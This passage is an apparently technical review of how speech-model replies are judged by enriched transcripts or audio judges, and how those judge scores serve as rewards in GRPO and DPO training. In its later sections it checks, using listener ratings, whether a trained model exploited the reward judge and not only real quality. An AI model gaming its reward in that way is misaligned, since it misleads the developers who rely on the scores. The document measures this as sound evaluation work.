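The audit's figures allow an estimate of how well each model would do if it first wrote an emotion tag and then judged from text. Accuracy at naming the emotion gives *a*, and accuracy when told it in text gives *b*. With only two emotions to choose from, a wrong tag always names the emotion that suits the other reply. If the judge follows wrong tags as readily as right ones, *c* is 1 − *b*. For Gemini 3 Pro:

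0.765 × 0.966 + 0.235 × 0.034 ≈ 0.747

This estimate is inferred, but the paper's appendix tests it directly. The researchers gave each model a transcript with the model's own predicted emotion and a warning that the prediction might be wrong. The table shows percent accuracy when the prompt told models to focus only on tone. The estimates come from the formula.

| Model | Names the emotion | Told in text | From audio | Describing first, estimate | Describing first, measured |
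|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 58.7 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.4 | 84.7 | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.6 |

All the estimates are within three points of the measurements, so the warning about wrong tags seems to have had little effect. Describing first helped most when a model could recognise the emotion but failed to use it. GPT-4o gained only about two points, which could be chance with 378 verdicts.

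Describing first raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by nine points, less than the 19% of all items on which it had both skills but failed to combine them. This is probably because describing first recovers most of those items but loses most of the roughly 11% that the model got right from audio despite failing at least one component test.

These results are probably better than a working pipeline would achieve, because a real captioner has to identify the emotion without being given two options. Without the instruction to focus on tone, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 82.8% with perfect tags and from 74.3% to 62.3% when describing first. Part of the judge loss can therefore come from a prompt that doesn't explain what the tags are for. But an instruction to ignore the words suits only a test like this one, because in ordinary use a judge also has to notice when a kind reply gives bad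 advice.

### When the user's mood changes during a conversation

The multi-turn items are 500 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair have the same words, but the user becomes upset at different points. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. Much later, the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. If the user sounds frazzled from the restaurant search onwards, the right reply acknowledges that the search failed. If the user sounds happy until the end, the right reply apologises for the unclear answer about the bathrooms.

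The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models that were told the user's emotion changes and asked to consider when and why. People scored 88–92% from audio.

| Model | Names the emotion of each user turn | Told in text | From audio | Describing first, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 69.2 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 59.3 |
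| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 49.3 |

Even with perfect tags, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below people. The tags gave the emotion of every turn, which is what the researchers varied between the two versions, so the gap is mainly judge loss. Without the hint that the emotion changes, the model's accuracy with perfect tags was 53.4%, close to guessing. A program could find the turn where the tags change and point it out to the judge, but the judge would still have to work out the cause.

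The length of the conversation doesn't seem to be the main problem. In an earlier version of the test, the user's last turn was enough to identify the right reply. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% on that version with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn.

Tag errors also accumulate over a conversation. With about five user turns and independent errors, 88.9% accuracy per turn would leave only about 56% of conversations with every tag right. If the judge is right 70% of the time in those conversations and guesses in the rest, its overall accuracy would be 61%, close to the measured 61.9%. This is also an inference, and it is rough because a captioner that misreads a voice once will probably misread it again, so the errors are probably not independent.

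## Choosing between an enriched transcript and a judge that hears the audio

The strongest argument for audio judges is that a recording contains everything a captioner could write about the voice, and more, so a judge that used the recording well should never do worse than one that reads a description of it. Audio judges also need no captioner or list of labels, and they can respond to a hesitation that no tag covers.

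One argument for enriched transcripts is that current models don't use recordings well. In the audit by Miller and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro did better when it first named the user's emotion and then judged from text, even though the recording already contained that information. A developer can also test and replace a captioner separately, whereas an audio judge interprets the recording and judges the reply in one step.

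The choice therefore depends on how well a particular model uses sound for a particular task, and studies of this give very different answers.

### Where audio judges match listeners

The most favourable result comes from *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. In one task, four speech models read 20 sentences with detailed instructions, such as to change pace partway through, stress a certain word or sob. In the other, each model played both parts in 20 dialogues. The judges and four people scored the recordings one at a time, from 1 to 5. The table gives average Pearson correlations.

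| Pair of raters | Instructed style | Role-play style |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o-audio and a person | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with human raters slightly more than the raters agreed with each other, but a judge could agree with them even more. Gemini's score for each recording combined five verdicts, which removes some random variation, while each person gave one score. If the raters were equally reliable and made independent errors, a judge that matched the average of a very large panel would correlate with one rater at about 0.77 (√0.596) on instructed style and about 0.50 (√0.253) on role-play. Gemini came fairly close to that limit on instructed style but fell well short on role-play.

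Chiang and colleagues did not test a text judge. A transcript would have revealed some of the speech models' faults. For example, two of the models sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing.

GPT-4o-audio also rated realism much too high. On a scale from 0 (probably not from humans) to 1 (probably from humans), it gave GPT-4o-mini-audio's dialogues an average of 0.96, while people gave them 0.43.

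### Where audio judges fall short

*AudioJudge* asks GPT-4o-audio narrower questions. The model was right 46.0% of the time when judging whether two recordings of a word had the same pronunciation, and 46.9% when judging which of two clips had faster speech. Guessing would give 50%, and two people averaged 69.5% on pronunciation and 77.8% on speed. In 49.2% of the speed comparisons, the model called the second clip faster whichever order the clips came in. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised its accuracy to 66.5% on pronunciation but only 55.3% on speed.

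Enrichment would help a text judge assess speaking rate, but not pronunciation. The paper defines speaking rate as speech sounds per second, which a program can calculate from a timed transcript. But a transcript usually spells a word the same way however the speaker pronounced it, so a text judge would miss most pronunciation errors.

*ParaPairAudioBench* covers more kinds of delivery. For each of its 5,175 pairs of clips, the judge picks the one that better fits a target style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender, or calls a tie. Six people averaged 79.2% on a sample of 250 pairs. Five audio judges averaged 47.2%, 32 points lower.

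That average includes some weak models. SpeechJudge-7B, which was trained to judge naturalness, scored only 33.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 61.5%, about 18 points below people. GPT-4o Audio scored 46.4%, Kimi-Audio-7B 50.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 44.0%.

Most of Gemini's errors came from naming a winner when the correct answer was a tie. The table gives percent accuracy and leaves out speaking rate, which had no ties. Gemini scored 88.9% on speaking rate, and people scored 91.0%.

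| Quality | Clear winner: Gemini | Clear winner: people | Tie: Gemini | Tie: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 79.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 | 85.3 |
| Emphasis | 82.3 | 95.3 | 19.3 | 76.0 |
| Age | 77.5 | 66.7 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| Gender | 84.9 | 86.0 | 43.4 | 75.3 |

Ties also seem to explain a result that the paper attributes to the judges' reliance on words. On style, Gemini scored 83.8% when both clips had the same words and 36.6% when the words differed. But the published figures for all five models fit almost exactly if every tie was between clips with different words. If so, Gemini scored about 74% on the pairs that had different words and a clear winner, which means the different words lowered its score by about 10 points, not 47.

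Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) compared text and audio more directly in *GSRM*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same dialogues in both forms and asked how human the speech sounded. One prompt contained the recordings and five scored examples, while the other contained written measurements of each vowel's pitch, loudness and length.

On one set of dialogues, the correlation with human scores was −0.050 for scores based on audio and 0.133 for those based on text. On a second set, from a different speech system, the correlations were 0.140 and 0.193. Text did better both times, but all four figures are far below the agreement of about 0.53 between two groups of listeners. The text-based scores also differed more from human scores in absolute terms, so the results only narrowly favor descriptions over audio.

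### Why the studies disagree

How well an audio judge compares two clips depends heavily on how much they differ. GPT-4o's audio model scored 46.9% on speaking rate in *AudioJudge* but 77.6% in *ParaPairAudioBench*. *AudioJudge* uses pairs of utterances from one speaker that may differ only slightly in speed, while *ParaPairAudioBench* compares readings of the same words at rates labelled as different.

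As in ParaS2S, ranking whole systems is easier than judging single replies. When GPT-4o-audio compared replies from 13 speech systems, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.731, even though it couldn't reliably tell which of two clips was faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.912 with separate prompts for words, sound quality and delivery.

The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging also matters, but it can't explain the disagreement. On three sets of speech-quality ratings, GPT-4o-audio picked the better clip 65.5% to 70.5% of the time when it compared clips directly. When it scored each clip separately and the scores were compared, accuracy fell to between 46.5% and 52.8%. Yet Chiang and colleagues got their good results from pointwise scores. Their scale for instructed style depends on how many of the requested vocal effects are present, which gives the judge something more definite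 to check than general quality or naturalness. The MTalk-Bench results don't fit this pattern as well, because text judges had their clearest advantage there on checklists.

The standard a judge has to meet also depends on how much human raters agree with each other, which varies widely. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, the raters' Fleiss' kappa was 0.67, so a judge had to be good to match them. On Chiang and colleagues' role-play task, people agreed with each other so weakly that even GPT-4o-audio agreed with them more than they did with each other.

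### What newer audio models change

Most of these comparisons used Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4o. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models and three trained raters at Salesforce scored 209 recorded customer-support calls from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including clarity, natural delivery and the handling of interruptions. The researchers had added faults to 57 of the calls.

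| Judge | Qualities on which at least 60% of scores were within one point of the human average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked calls about as well as the others, but its audio clarity scores averaged 1.52 points lower than people's. A developer who changes the model therefore has to check the new model's scores against listeners' scores again.

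The one-point test is easy to pass when nearly all calls are good. Raters gave accent handling an average of 4.88, so a program that always answered 5 would be within one point on at least 88% of calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash was within one point on 92.3%. Rank correlations aren't much more informative here, because on the calls without added faults, the raters' correlation with each other did not exceed 0.27 on any quality.

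The added faults provide a clearer test. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by clipping the sound, people lowered their clarity scores for all eight, but Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't lower its clarity score for any. Instead, it lowered its score for natural delivery on four of them, while people left their delivery scores for all eight no lower than before. The model apparently detected the distortion and mistook it for a fault in the speaker's delivery. A text judge could avoid this error, because a simple program can detect clipping and write "recording distorted" in the transcript.

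A newer model also calls ties less often than people do. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), Japanese listeners and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of Japanese recordings with an English original. On qualities such as emotion and timing, people chose a tie 55.1% of the time and Gemini 19.8%. Gemini picked the better recording overall in 71.3% of comparisons. A listener matched the majority of a three-person panel 85.8% of the time, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each listener's own vote counted towards the majority.

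### Detecting unsafe speech

A threat can depend on the voice, which is a reason to let safety judges hear the audio. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) built a benchmark of 24,000 unsafe spoken dialogues from 100 safe ones. For each new dialogue, GPT-4o rewrote one turn to make it unsafe, in one of eight categories (such as harassment or deception) and at one of five severity levels. A synthesiser then spoke the new turn. Judges gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1.

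If s₀ is the average score for safe dialogues and sᵢ the average at severity i, the judge's sensitivity is the smallest drop at any level:

sensitivity = minᵢ (s₀ − sᵢ)

Ivry and Watanabe also calculated how often a judge gave the more severe of two levels the lower average score.

LLaMA-3.1-8B, which read only text, was the most sensitive judge in the main comparison. Its sensitivity was 0.457 with true transcripts, while the best of three audio models, Audio Flamingo 3, reached 0.280, with or without the recording. LLaMA's sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper-Large, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the evidence of harm is in a few words, so one recognition error can remove it.

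Audio was more useful for ordering cases by severity. Judges ordered them better with both audio and text than with text alone in seven of the eight categories. For hate speech, the share of severity levels in the right order rose from about 0.54 to 0.71.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. With Whisper-Large transcripts, Gemini correctly ordered 40% of the pairs of severity levels from text alone and 80% when it also had the recording. Its sensitivity was 0.015 either way.

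Ivry and Watanabe tested whether judges used the voice or only the words by reversing each 160-millisecond piece of the audio, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rise and fall of the voice. Some effects on the scores remained, so the judges responded to more than words. However, the effects clearly different from zero were small and negative, which suggests that the voice influenced these judges without making them more accurate.

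The benchmark can't show how much tone matters for safety, because the researchers made the dialogues unsafe by changing the words. A different test is needed to show whether a judge recognises a threat when the words themselves are harmless.

### Judges trained for speech

A developer with enough labelled examples can train an audio model to judge. Three such judges start from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model with about seven billion parameters. WavReward (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) scores whole spoken dialogues, SageLM (Ge and colleagues) compares two replies, and GSRM (Shen and colleagues) rates how human a voice sounds.

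| Judge | Labelled data | Test | Trained judge | Untrained audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavReward | 30,000 scored dialogues | Dialogues with unstated emotional needs | 74.3% | GPT-4o-audio, 53.6% |
| SageLM | 324,774 comparisons | Replies to an implied emotion | 97.3% | Qwen2.5-Omni, 35.1% |
| GSRM | 31,000 human ratings | Naturalness of an unfamiliar speech system | r = 0.465 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, r = 0.140 |

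The improvements are large, but the first two tests resemble the training data. Ji and colleagues gave synthetic dialogues 1 point for irrelevant words, 3 for suitable words in the wrong manner and 5 when both were right, then had experts check the scores. A trained judge can learn this scoring rule. On 120 recordings of people talking to real speech models, WavReward still scored 80.8%, against 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio.

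SageLM's wrong replies usually expressed an emotion of the opposite kind, such as anger instead of happiness, which is easier to detect than a slightly cold voice. SageLM also receives the user's request as text, so it can't take the user's tone of voice into account, and neither can TRACE.

Training may not always need so many human labels. Huo and colleagues used about 300 labelled comparisons to guide Gemini 3.1 Pro as it labelled more than 10,000 others, then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on Gemini's labels. The smaller model picked the better recording 69.5% of the time, about as often as Gemini did. A trained judge may still need new labels for another language or kind of conversation.

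### Combining audio with written evidence

A developer can also have one audio model describe the voice and then judge, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Miller and colleagues' audit. GSRM is trained to do the same. It writes notes on the strengths and weaknesses of each utterance in the recording, then gives its scores. When Shen and colleagues trained it without the notes, its correlation with listeners' ratings fell by about 0.08. Leaving pitch out of the evidence lowered it by more than 0.12.

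An auditor can also check the notes, as with an enriched transcript. But the model still has the recording when it gives the score, so correcting a wrong note may not change the score.

Another option is to give the judge the recording and the tags together. The danger is that the judge copies a wrong tag and ignores the sound, as most of the models in Park and colleagues' study did. Huo and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the judge probabilities instead of labels:

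1. They measure both recordings, for example for similarity to the original speaker's voice, and calculate the difference.
2. They keep a measurement only if it helps predict human verdicts on comparisons that it wasn't fitted to.
3. They convert the difference into probabilities that people would prefer A, call a tie or prefer B.
4. The judge receives these probabilities with the recordings, and the prompt allows it to overrule them.

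The third step uses a standard statistical model:

(P_A, P_tie, P_B) = softmax(α + βz)

Here z is the difference on a standard scale, and the researchers fit α and β to the human verdicts. Softmax turns three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. No measurement for audio faults such as clicks passed the second step, so the judge received no hint about them.

The hints raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the separate qualities from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100 (an F1 averaged over A, tie and B). They also reduced the average gap between its tie rate and people's from 35.2 to 24.8 points. Accuracy on the overall winner fell from 71.3% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The design is therefore most useful to developers who need to know what is wrong with a voice.

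In *AudioJudge*, adding only a transcript to the audio barely changed GPT-4o-audio's average accuracy, which fell by about a percentage point across six tasks. Correct transcripts raised its accuracy on pronunciation from 46.0% to 63.0% but lowered it on speaking rate from 46.9% to 39.1%.

### Matching the input to the task

The voice rarely matters for factual answers, and a good transcript works as well as a recording. On 7,800 spoken versions of chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human preferences 56.8% of the time when given the original text and 56.1% when given the audio. It matched them 53.1% of the time when given transcripts from Whisper-base, a small speech recogniser.

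Recognition errors can do more harm when they affect one system more than another. Ge and colleagues found that Whisper made many mistakes transcribing Kimi-Audio's replies because of their pace and intonation, which led GPT-4o, the text judge, to favour the competing model. GPT-4o was right 53.8% of the time in that comparison, while SageLM was right 81.0% of the time. Developers should therefore compare recognition errors across systems before trusting a ranking based on transcripts.

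Some faults in speech can also be detected from text. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tests whether Gemini can detect gibberish from transcripts. Gemini agreed with the majority of eight listeners on 36 of 40 clips. In the other four, most listeners heard gibberish that Gemini missed, so the transcripts may have made garbled speech look more coherent than it was.

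The case for a judge that hears the audio is strongest for voice acting, because the performance is what is being judged and a short description leaves most of it out. Even there, people should decide close comparisons. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) compares generated dramatic speech with real recordings, and its automated judge's agreement with the majority of listeners ranged from 65.9% to 81.6% across six qualities. The scoring gives half credit when only the judge or only the listener majority calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

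Hearing the audio helps a judge less with turn-taking. The text judge in Game-Time did about as well as the audio judge, and a program can calculate delays and overlaps exactly. On the support calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for how interruptions sounded correlated at only 0.11 with a rater's, compared with 0.25 between raters.

When two inputs work equally well, cost usually favours text, as it did with TRACE.

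| Situation | Input the evidence favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Plain transcript from an accurate recogniser | Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well from text as from audio in *AudioJudge* |
| Empathy | Enriched transcript that includes the user's emotion, or an audio model that names the emotion before judging | The text judge in ParaS2S beat the audio judge even with captioners' labels, and naming the emotion first helped Gemini 3 Pro |
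| Voice acting | Recording, with a list of the required vocal effects; people for close comparisons | Gemini 2.5 Pro matched listeners on instructed style, but audio judges handle ties badly |
| Turn-taking | Timed transcript, with a program to do the arithmetic | Text did about as well as audio in Game-Time, for less money |
| Safety review | Transcript, plus the recording where recognition is unreliable or tone could carry a threat | Text was the most sensitive input for Ivry and Watanabe, but recognition errors removed much of its lead; threats carried by tone remain untested |

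## Using the judge's score to train a speech model

A judge that can score thousands of replies can also help train the model that produces them. The speech model generates several replies to a request, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Early work of this kind gave the judge only a plain transcript.

### Align-SLM: feedback on the words alone

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) trained TWIST, a model that continues a spoken passage without generating text. It sampled several continuations for each prompt of about three seconds of audiobook speech and transcribed them with Whisper. Mistral 7B, a small text model, then scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was as a continuation. Each training pair contained a "chosen" continuation that scored at least 3 and a "rejected" continuation that scored 1. A second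 round raised these thresholds to 4 and 2.

The researchers trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)] )

In this formula, y₁ is the chosen continuation, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO uses pairs prepared in advance, which suited this project because running the recogniser and the judge during training would have taken too much computation.

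For each of 100 passages, ten people rated how meaningful the continuations were. The average rating rose from 3.48 to 3.73 out of 5 with training. The original audiobook continuations, which sometimes depend on earlier parts of the book, averaged 3.50.

The choice of score affected how much the model improved. In a test with a smaller TWIST model, rewarding predictable wording cut perplexity (lower means more predictable) from 114.9 to 52.1, but GPT-4o's rating of the continuations barely moved, from 1.82 to 1.85. Training on Mistral's scores instead raised the rating to 2.06.

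The judge read only plain transcripts, so its score could not teach the model how to speak. Lin and colleagues list speaking style and prosody among the aspects they left out.

### From the text judge to a faster reward model

Yang and colleagues brought delivery into the score with ParaS2SAlign, the training method that accompanies their benchmark. They started from Kimi-Audio, an open speech model with strong general abilities but a poor score on the benchmark, and trained it in five steps:

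1. **Demonstrations.** A text model that knew the user's true state wrote a suitable reply and a tone description. A synthesiser read each reply ten times, a filter removed readings with wrong words, and people selected good ones. Kimi-Audio learned to reproduce these replies. The full set covers 10,000 prompts and 100 hours of paired speech.
2. **Sampling.** The fine-tuned model gave 32 varied replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts, or up to 320,000 replies.
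3. **Scoring.** The enriched-transcript judge scored each reply from 1 to 5.
4. **Distillation.** Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio model, learned to predict the judge's score from the two recordings and the scoring guide.
5. **Reinforcement learning.** The speech model answered up to 100,000 prompts without labels, and the distilled model scored its replies.

The first step is necessary because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes shows. A model that answers an anxious user and a delighted one the same way gets few good scores to learn from. A model fine-tuned on only five hours of demonstrations produced too few good replies to train a reliable reward model, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

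The text judge is distilled into one audio model because that model can score replies much faster. The text judge needs several captioners and a call to GPT-4.1 for each reply, and the speech model produces 256 replies for every training update.

After distillation, the speech model's reward comes from an audio judge that imitates a text judge, rather than from an enriched transcript. The reward has no accompanying tone description, so an auditor can't delete a line about loudness and score the reply again. The audio judge may also base its score on sounds that the captioner never described, if those sounds happened to accompany high scores in its training data. Random captioning errors may partly average out over 320,000 examples, but the audio judge will learn the consistent ones.

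Yang and colleagues don't report how closely the audio model's scores match those of the judge it imitates, or those of people. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.723 with experts' scores when its input included captioners' labels for the user. According to the main text, the reward used these labels, but the formula in the appendix uses the prompts' own style labels, which would make the training scores somewhat more accurate.

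In a similar project, *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) do measure what distillation preserves. They had GPT-4 score the empathy of written Mandarin dialogues with emotion annotations, then synthesised the dialogues as speech and trained Qwen3-Omni to predict the scores from the audio. The table gives Pearson correlations for the overall score.

| Audio model | With GPT-4's scores | With human ratings |
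|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| After training | 0.859 | 0.713 |

After training, the model predicted GPT-4's scores much better but human ratings only slightly better. A high correlation with the text judge would therefore be weak evidence that a distilled reward model agrees with listeners. GPT-4 also scored these dialogues before any audio existed, so its scores reflect how the voices were supposed to sound. If the synthesiser read a "gentle" line coldly, the audio model was still trained to give it the score for a gentle one.

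### GRPO with eight replies

For the last step, Yang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares replies to the same prompt. (The "policy" is the model in training.) The speech model gives eight replies, and each reply's score s becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's mean μ in standard deviations σ:

A = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose the eight replies to the user with the interview get scores of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.12.

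| Score | Number of replies | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +1.79 | Much more likely |
| 4 | 1 | +0.89 | More likely |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | No direct effect |
| 2 | 1 | −0.89 | Less likely |
| 1 | 1 | −1.79 | Much less likely |

If all eight replies in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Such ties were common when the researchers tried groups of two. Results dropped significantly with fewer than eight replies per group and didn't improve with more.

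Training uses only the differences between scores within a group, so some of the judge's errors do no harm. The text judge scored speech models' replies to emotional users about a point higher than experts did, but adding a point to all eight scores in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. Mistaking an anxious user for an excited one is much worse, because it can reverse the ranking of the replies.

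The correlation of 0.723 is also an imperfect guide to how well the judge can train a model. It covers replies from very different systems, including deliberately bad ones, while GRPO depends on ranking eight replies from one model to one user.

Small differences in score can also become large advantages. Tone often decides only the last point under the scoring guide, so once the model has learned to choose suitable words, many groups may consist of seven 4s and one 5. The 5 then has an advantage of +2.65, which is larger than the best reply's advantage in the table. If that extra point came from a captioner's error, training would strongly reinforce the error.

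For each token of a reply, GRPO maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated the reply. The clip removes any incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1 in a single round, so a few replies that score well by chance can't change the model too much. D is the drift penalty, an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. β is the weight on this penalty.

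The researchers tested different penalty weights on VoiceBench, a benchmark of general questions and instructions. Without the penalty, the model's score fell sharply because it lost some of its general abilities. When the weight was too high, the model couldn't change enough to learn the new behaviour. A weight of 0.2 largely preserved the old abilities and still let the model learn the new behaviour. The penalty probably also helps by keeping the replies close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score.

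Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also damage general abilities. After more than ten passes through the data, the model gave short answers even when users asked for detail, because the demonstrations were short. The warm-up for reinforcement learning therefore used only two passes.

### What the training achieved

The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The automatic score comes from the benchmark's text judge. The listeners are the ten outside raters, and their averages cover six categories.

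| System | Automatic score | Outside listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, untrained | 2.350 | 2.699 |
| Words-only system | 3.176 | 3.230 |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 3.955 | 3.996 |
| Kimi-Audio after GRPO | 4.382 | 4.303 |

The words-only system transcribes the user's speech, has a text model answer and reads the answer aloud, so it ignores the user's tone. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model, and GRPO adds 0.427 to the automatic score and 0.307 to the listeners' average score. The automatic score after GRPO, given as 4.382, appears to contain a small arithmetic error, because the six category scores behind it average 4.347. With that average, the automatic gain from GRPO is 0.392.

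Reinforcement learning also reduced the need for demonstrations, which people have to select by hand. A model fine-tuned on 20 hours of demonstrations and trained with GRPO scored higher than one fine-tuned on all 100 hours. But the method also needs 40,000 labelled clips to train the captioners and up to 320,000 verdicts from GPT-4.1, so it may not reduce the total cost.

### What the listeners' ratings can show

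The automatic score does not test the training independently, because the benchmark judge and the judge behind the reward both use GPT-4.1, the same scoring guide, the same speech recogniser and the same captioner for the reply's tone. They differ mainly in that the benchmark judge receives true labels for the user, while the reward judge receives captioners' guesses. If training taught the speech model to produce a voice that the shared captioner wrongly describes as "reassuring", both scores would rise.

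The listeners didn't use any of these parts of the reward, so their higher ratings are good evidence that GRPO made the replies better for people and didn't only raise the judge's score.

The smaller gain in listeners' scores does not by itself show that the model exploited the reward. Their gain was 81% of the automatic gain from fine-tuning, which used no reward, and 78% of the corrected gain from GRPO. If the GRPO gain had come mainly from exploiting the judge, the second percentage should have been much lower. The listeners may have used a narrower range of scores, perhaps because untrained listeners can miss subtle mismatches in tone. It is less likely that their scores were too close to the top of the scale to rise further, since the same people gave about 4.9 to a reference system with true labels for the user.

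These shares are rough because the listeners rated only a sample of the benchmark and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The next table shows how much GRPO added in each category. The last two categories contain recordings of human actors, and the others use synthetic speech.

| Category | Automatic gain | Listeners' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Emotion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.57 |
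| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Emotion, IEMOCAP | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Emotion, MELD | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The gender items contribute almost a third of the total gain on both measures. The guide rewards replies that guess what a user wants based on whether the voice sounds male or female. The listeners had not read the guide, but they also gave these items higher scores after GRPO. The gain therefore reflects a real preference, though a developer may still not want a model to learn this behaviour. Without the gender items, the listeners' average gain is 0.26.

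The result on MELD is more encouraging. Listeners rated the fine-tuned model 3.41 on these television clips, below GPT-4o's voice mode at 3.69, but GRPO raised its score to 3.86. The improvement from training on synthetic prompts therefore carried over to human speech.

It's unclear from the ratings how much of the gain came from a better voice. Listeners gave one score for how naturally the reply followed the user's speech, and a model can raise that score by choosing more sympathetic words in the same tone. The scoring guide makes this likely, because words alone can earn 4 of the 5 points. To measure the voice's contribution, the researchers could train a second model with the tone description removed from the judge's input and have listeners compare its replies with the first model's. A third model, trained on plain transcripts, would show what the tags on the user's speech contribute.

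### Other systems that train on descriptions

The closest system from 2026 keeps the description in every reward. StepAudio 3 Gen generates speech and other audio from written instructions. According to the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), a captioner describes each output during reinforcement learning, and a text model scores from 0 to 100 how well the caption matches the instruction. The reward combines the average of four such scores, s, with the recogniser's error rate on the words, e:

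R = (s / 100) × exp(−3e), or 0 if e is above 0.5

An output with a style score of 90 and 10% word errors gets a reward of 0.67, while one with a style score of 70 and no errors gets 0.70. Good delivery therefore can't make up for badly garbled words. The model trains with GRPO on groups of 16, and the program discards groups whose rewards barely differ.

An auditor could read the caption behind any of these rewards, which is impossible with ParaS2SAlign's distilled model. But, as with STEB's repeated scoring, averaging doesn't correct a captioning error. The developers also used the captioner to help select natural conversational speech for fine-tuning, so anything it misses could affect both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In blind tests of voices generated from written descriptions, listeners preferred StepAudio 3 Gen to its competitors 75.5% of the time. The report doesn't compare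 the model before and after reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much the captions contributed.

This task is also easier to score than conversation. The instruction states what the voice should sound like, whereas a judge of spoken replies must work that out from the user's words and tone.

The reward model in *EchoChat* (2026) receives the user's recording, a written description of the user's inferred emotional state, and the spoken reply without a written description. It scores the content from 0 to 5 and gives the voice 1 if it suits that state and 0 if it doesn't. Separate scores let a developer see whether the reward came from the words or the voice, but a barely suitable voice gets the same score as an excellent one.

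Preference training with a distilled judge's scores doesn't always beat fine-tuning on demonstrations. Jia and colleagues used their audio model's scores to build DPO pairs for GLM-4-Voice, another open speech model. A GPT-4 judge that read transcripts and emotion labels rated the DPO model 3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.31 before training and 3.40 after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate comparison with reference replies, the same kind of judge slightly favoured DPO, so neither method was clearly better. This doesn't contradict the ParaS2S result, because DPO apparently started from the original GLM-4-Voice, while ParaS2S applied GRPO to a model that had already learned from demonstrations. People did not rate any of the trained models.

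Other systems avoid captions. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds preference pairs from two spoken versions of the same text. The preferred version is the one whose emotion, as measured by a speech network, is closer to that of a human recording. Because the words are identical, these pairs can teach only delivery, a restriction that ParaS2SAlign's single score can't guarantee.

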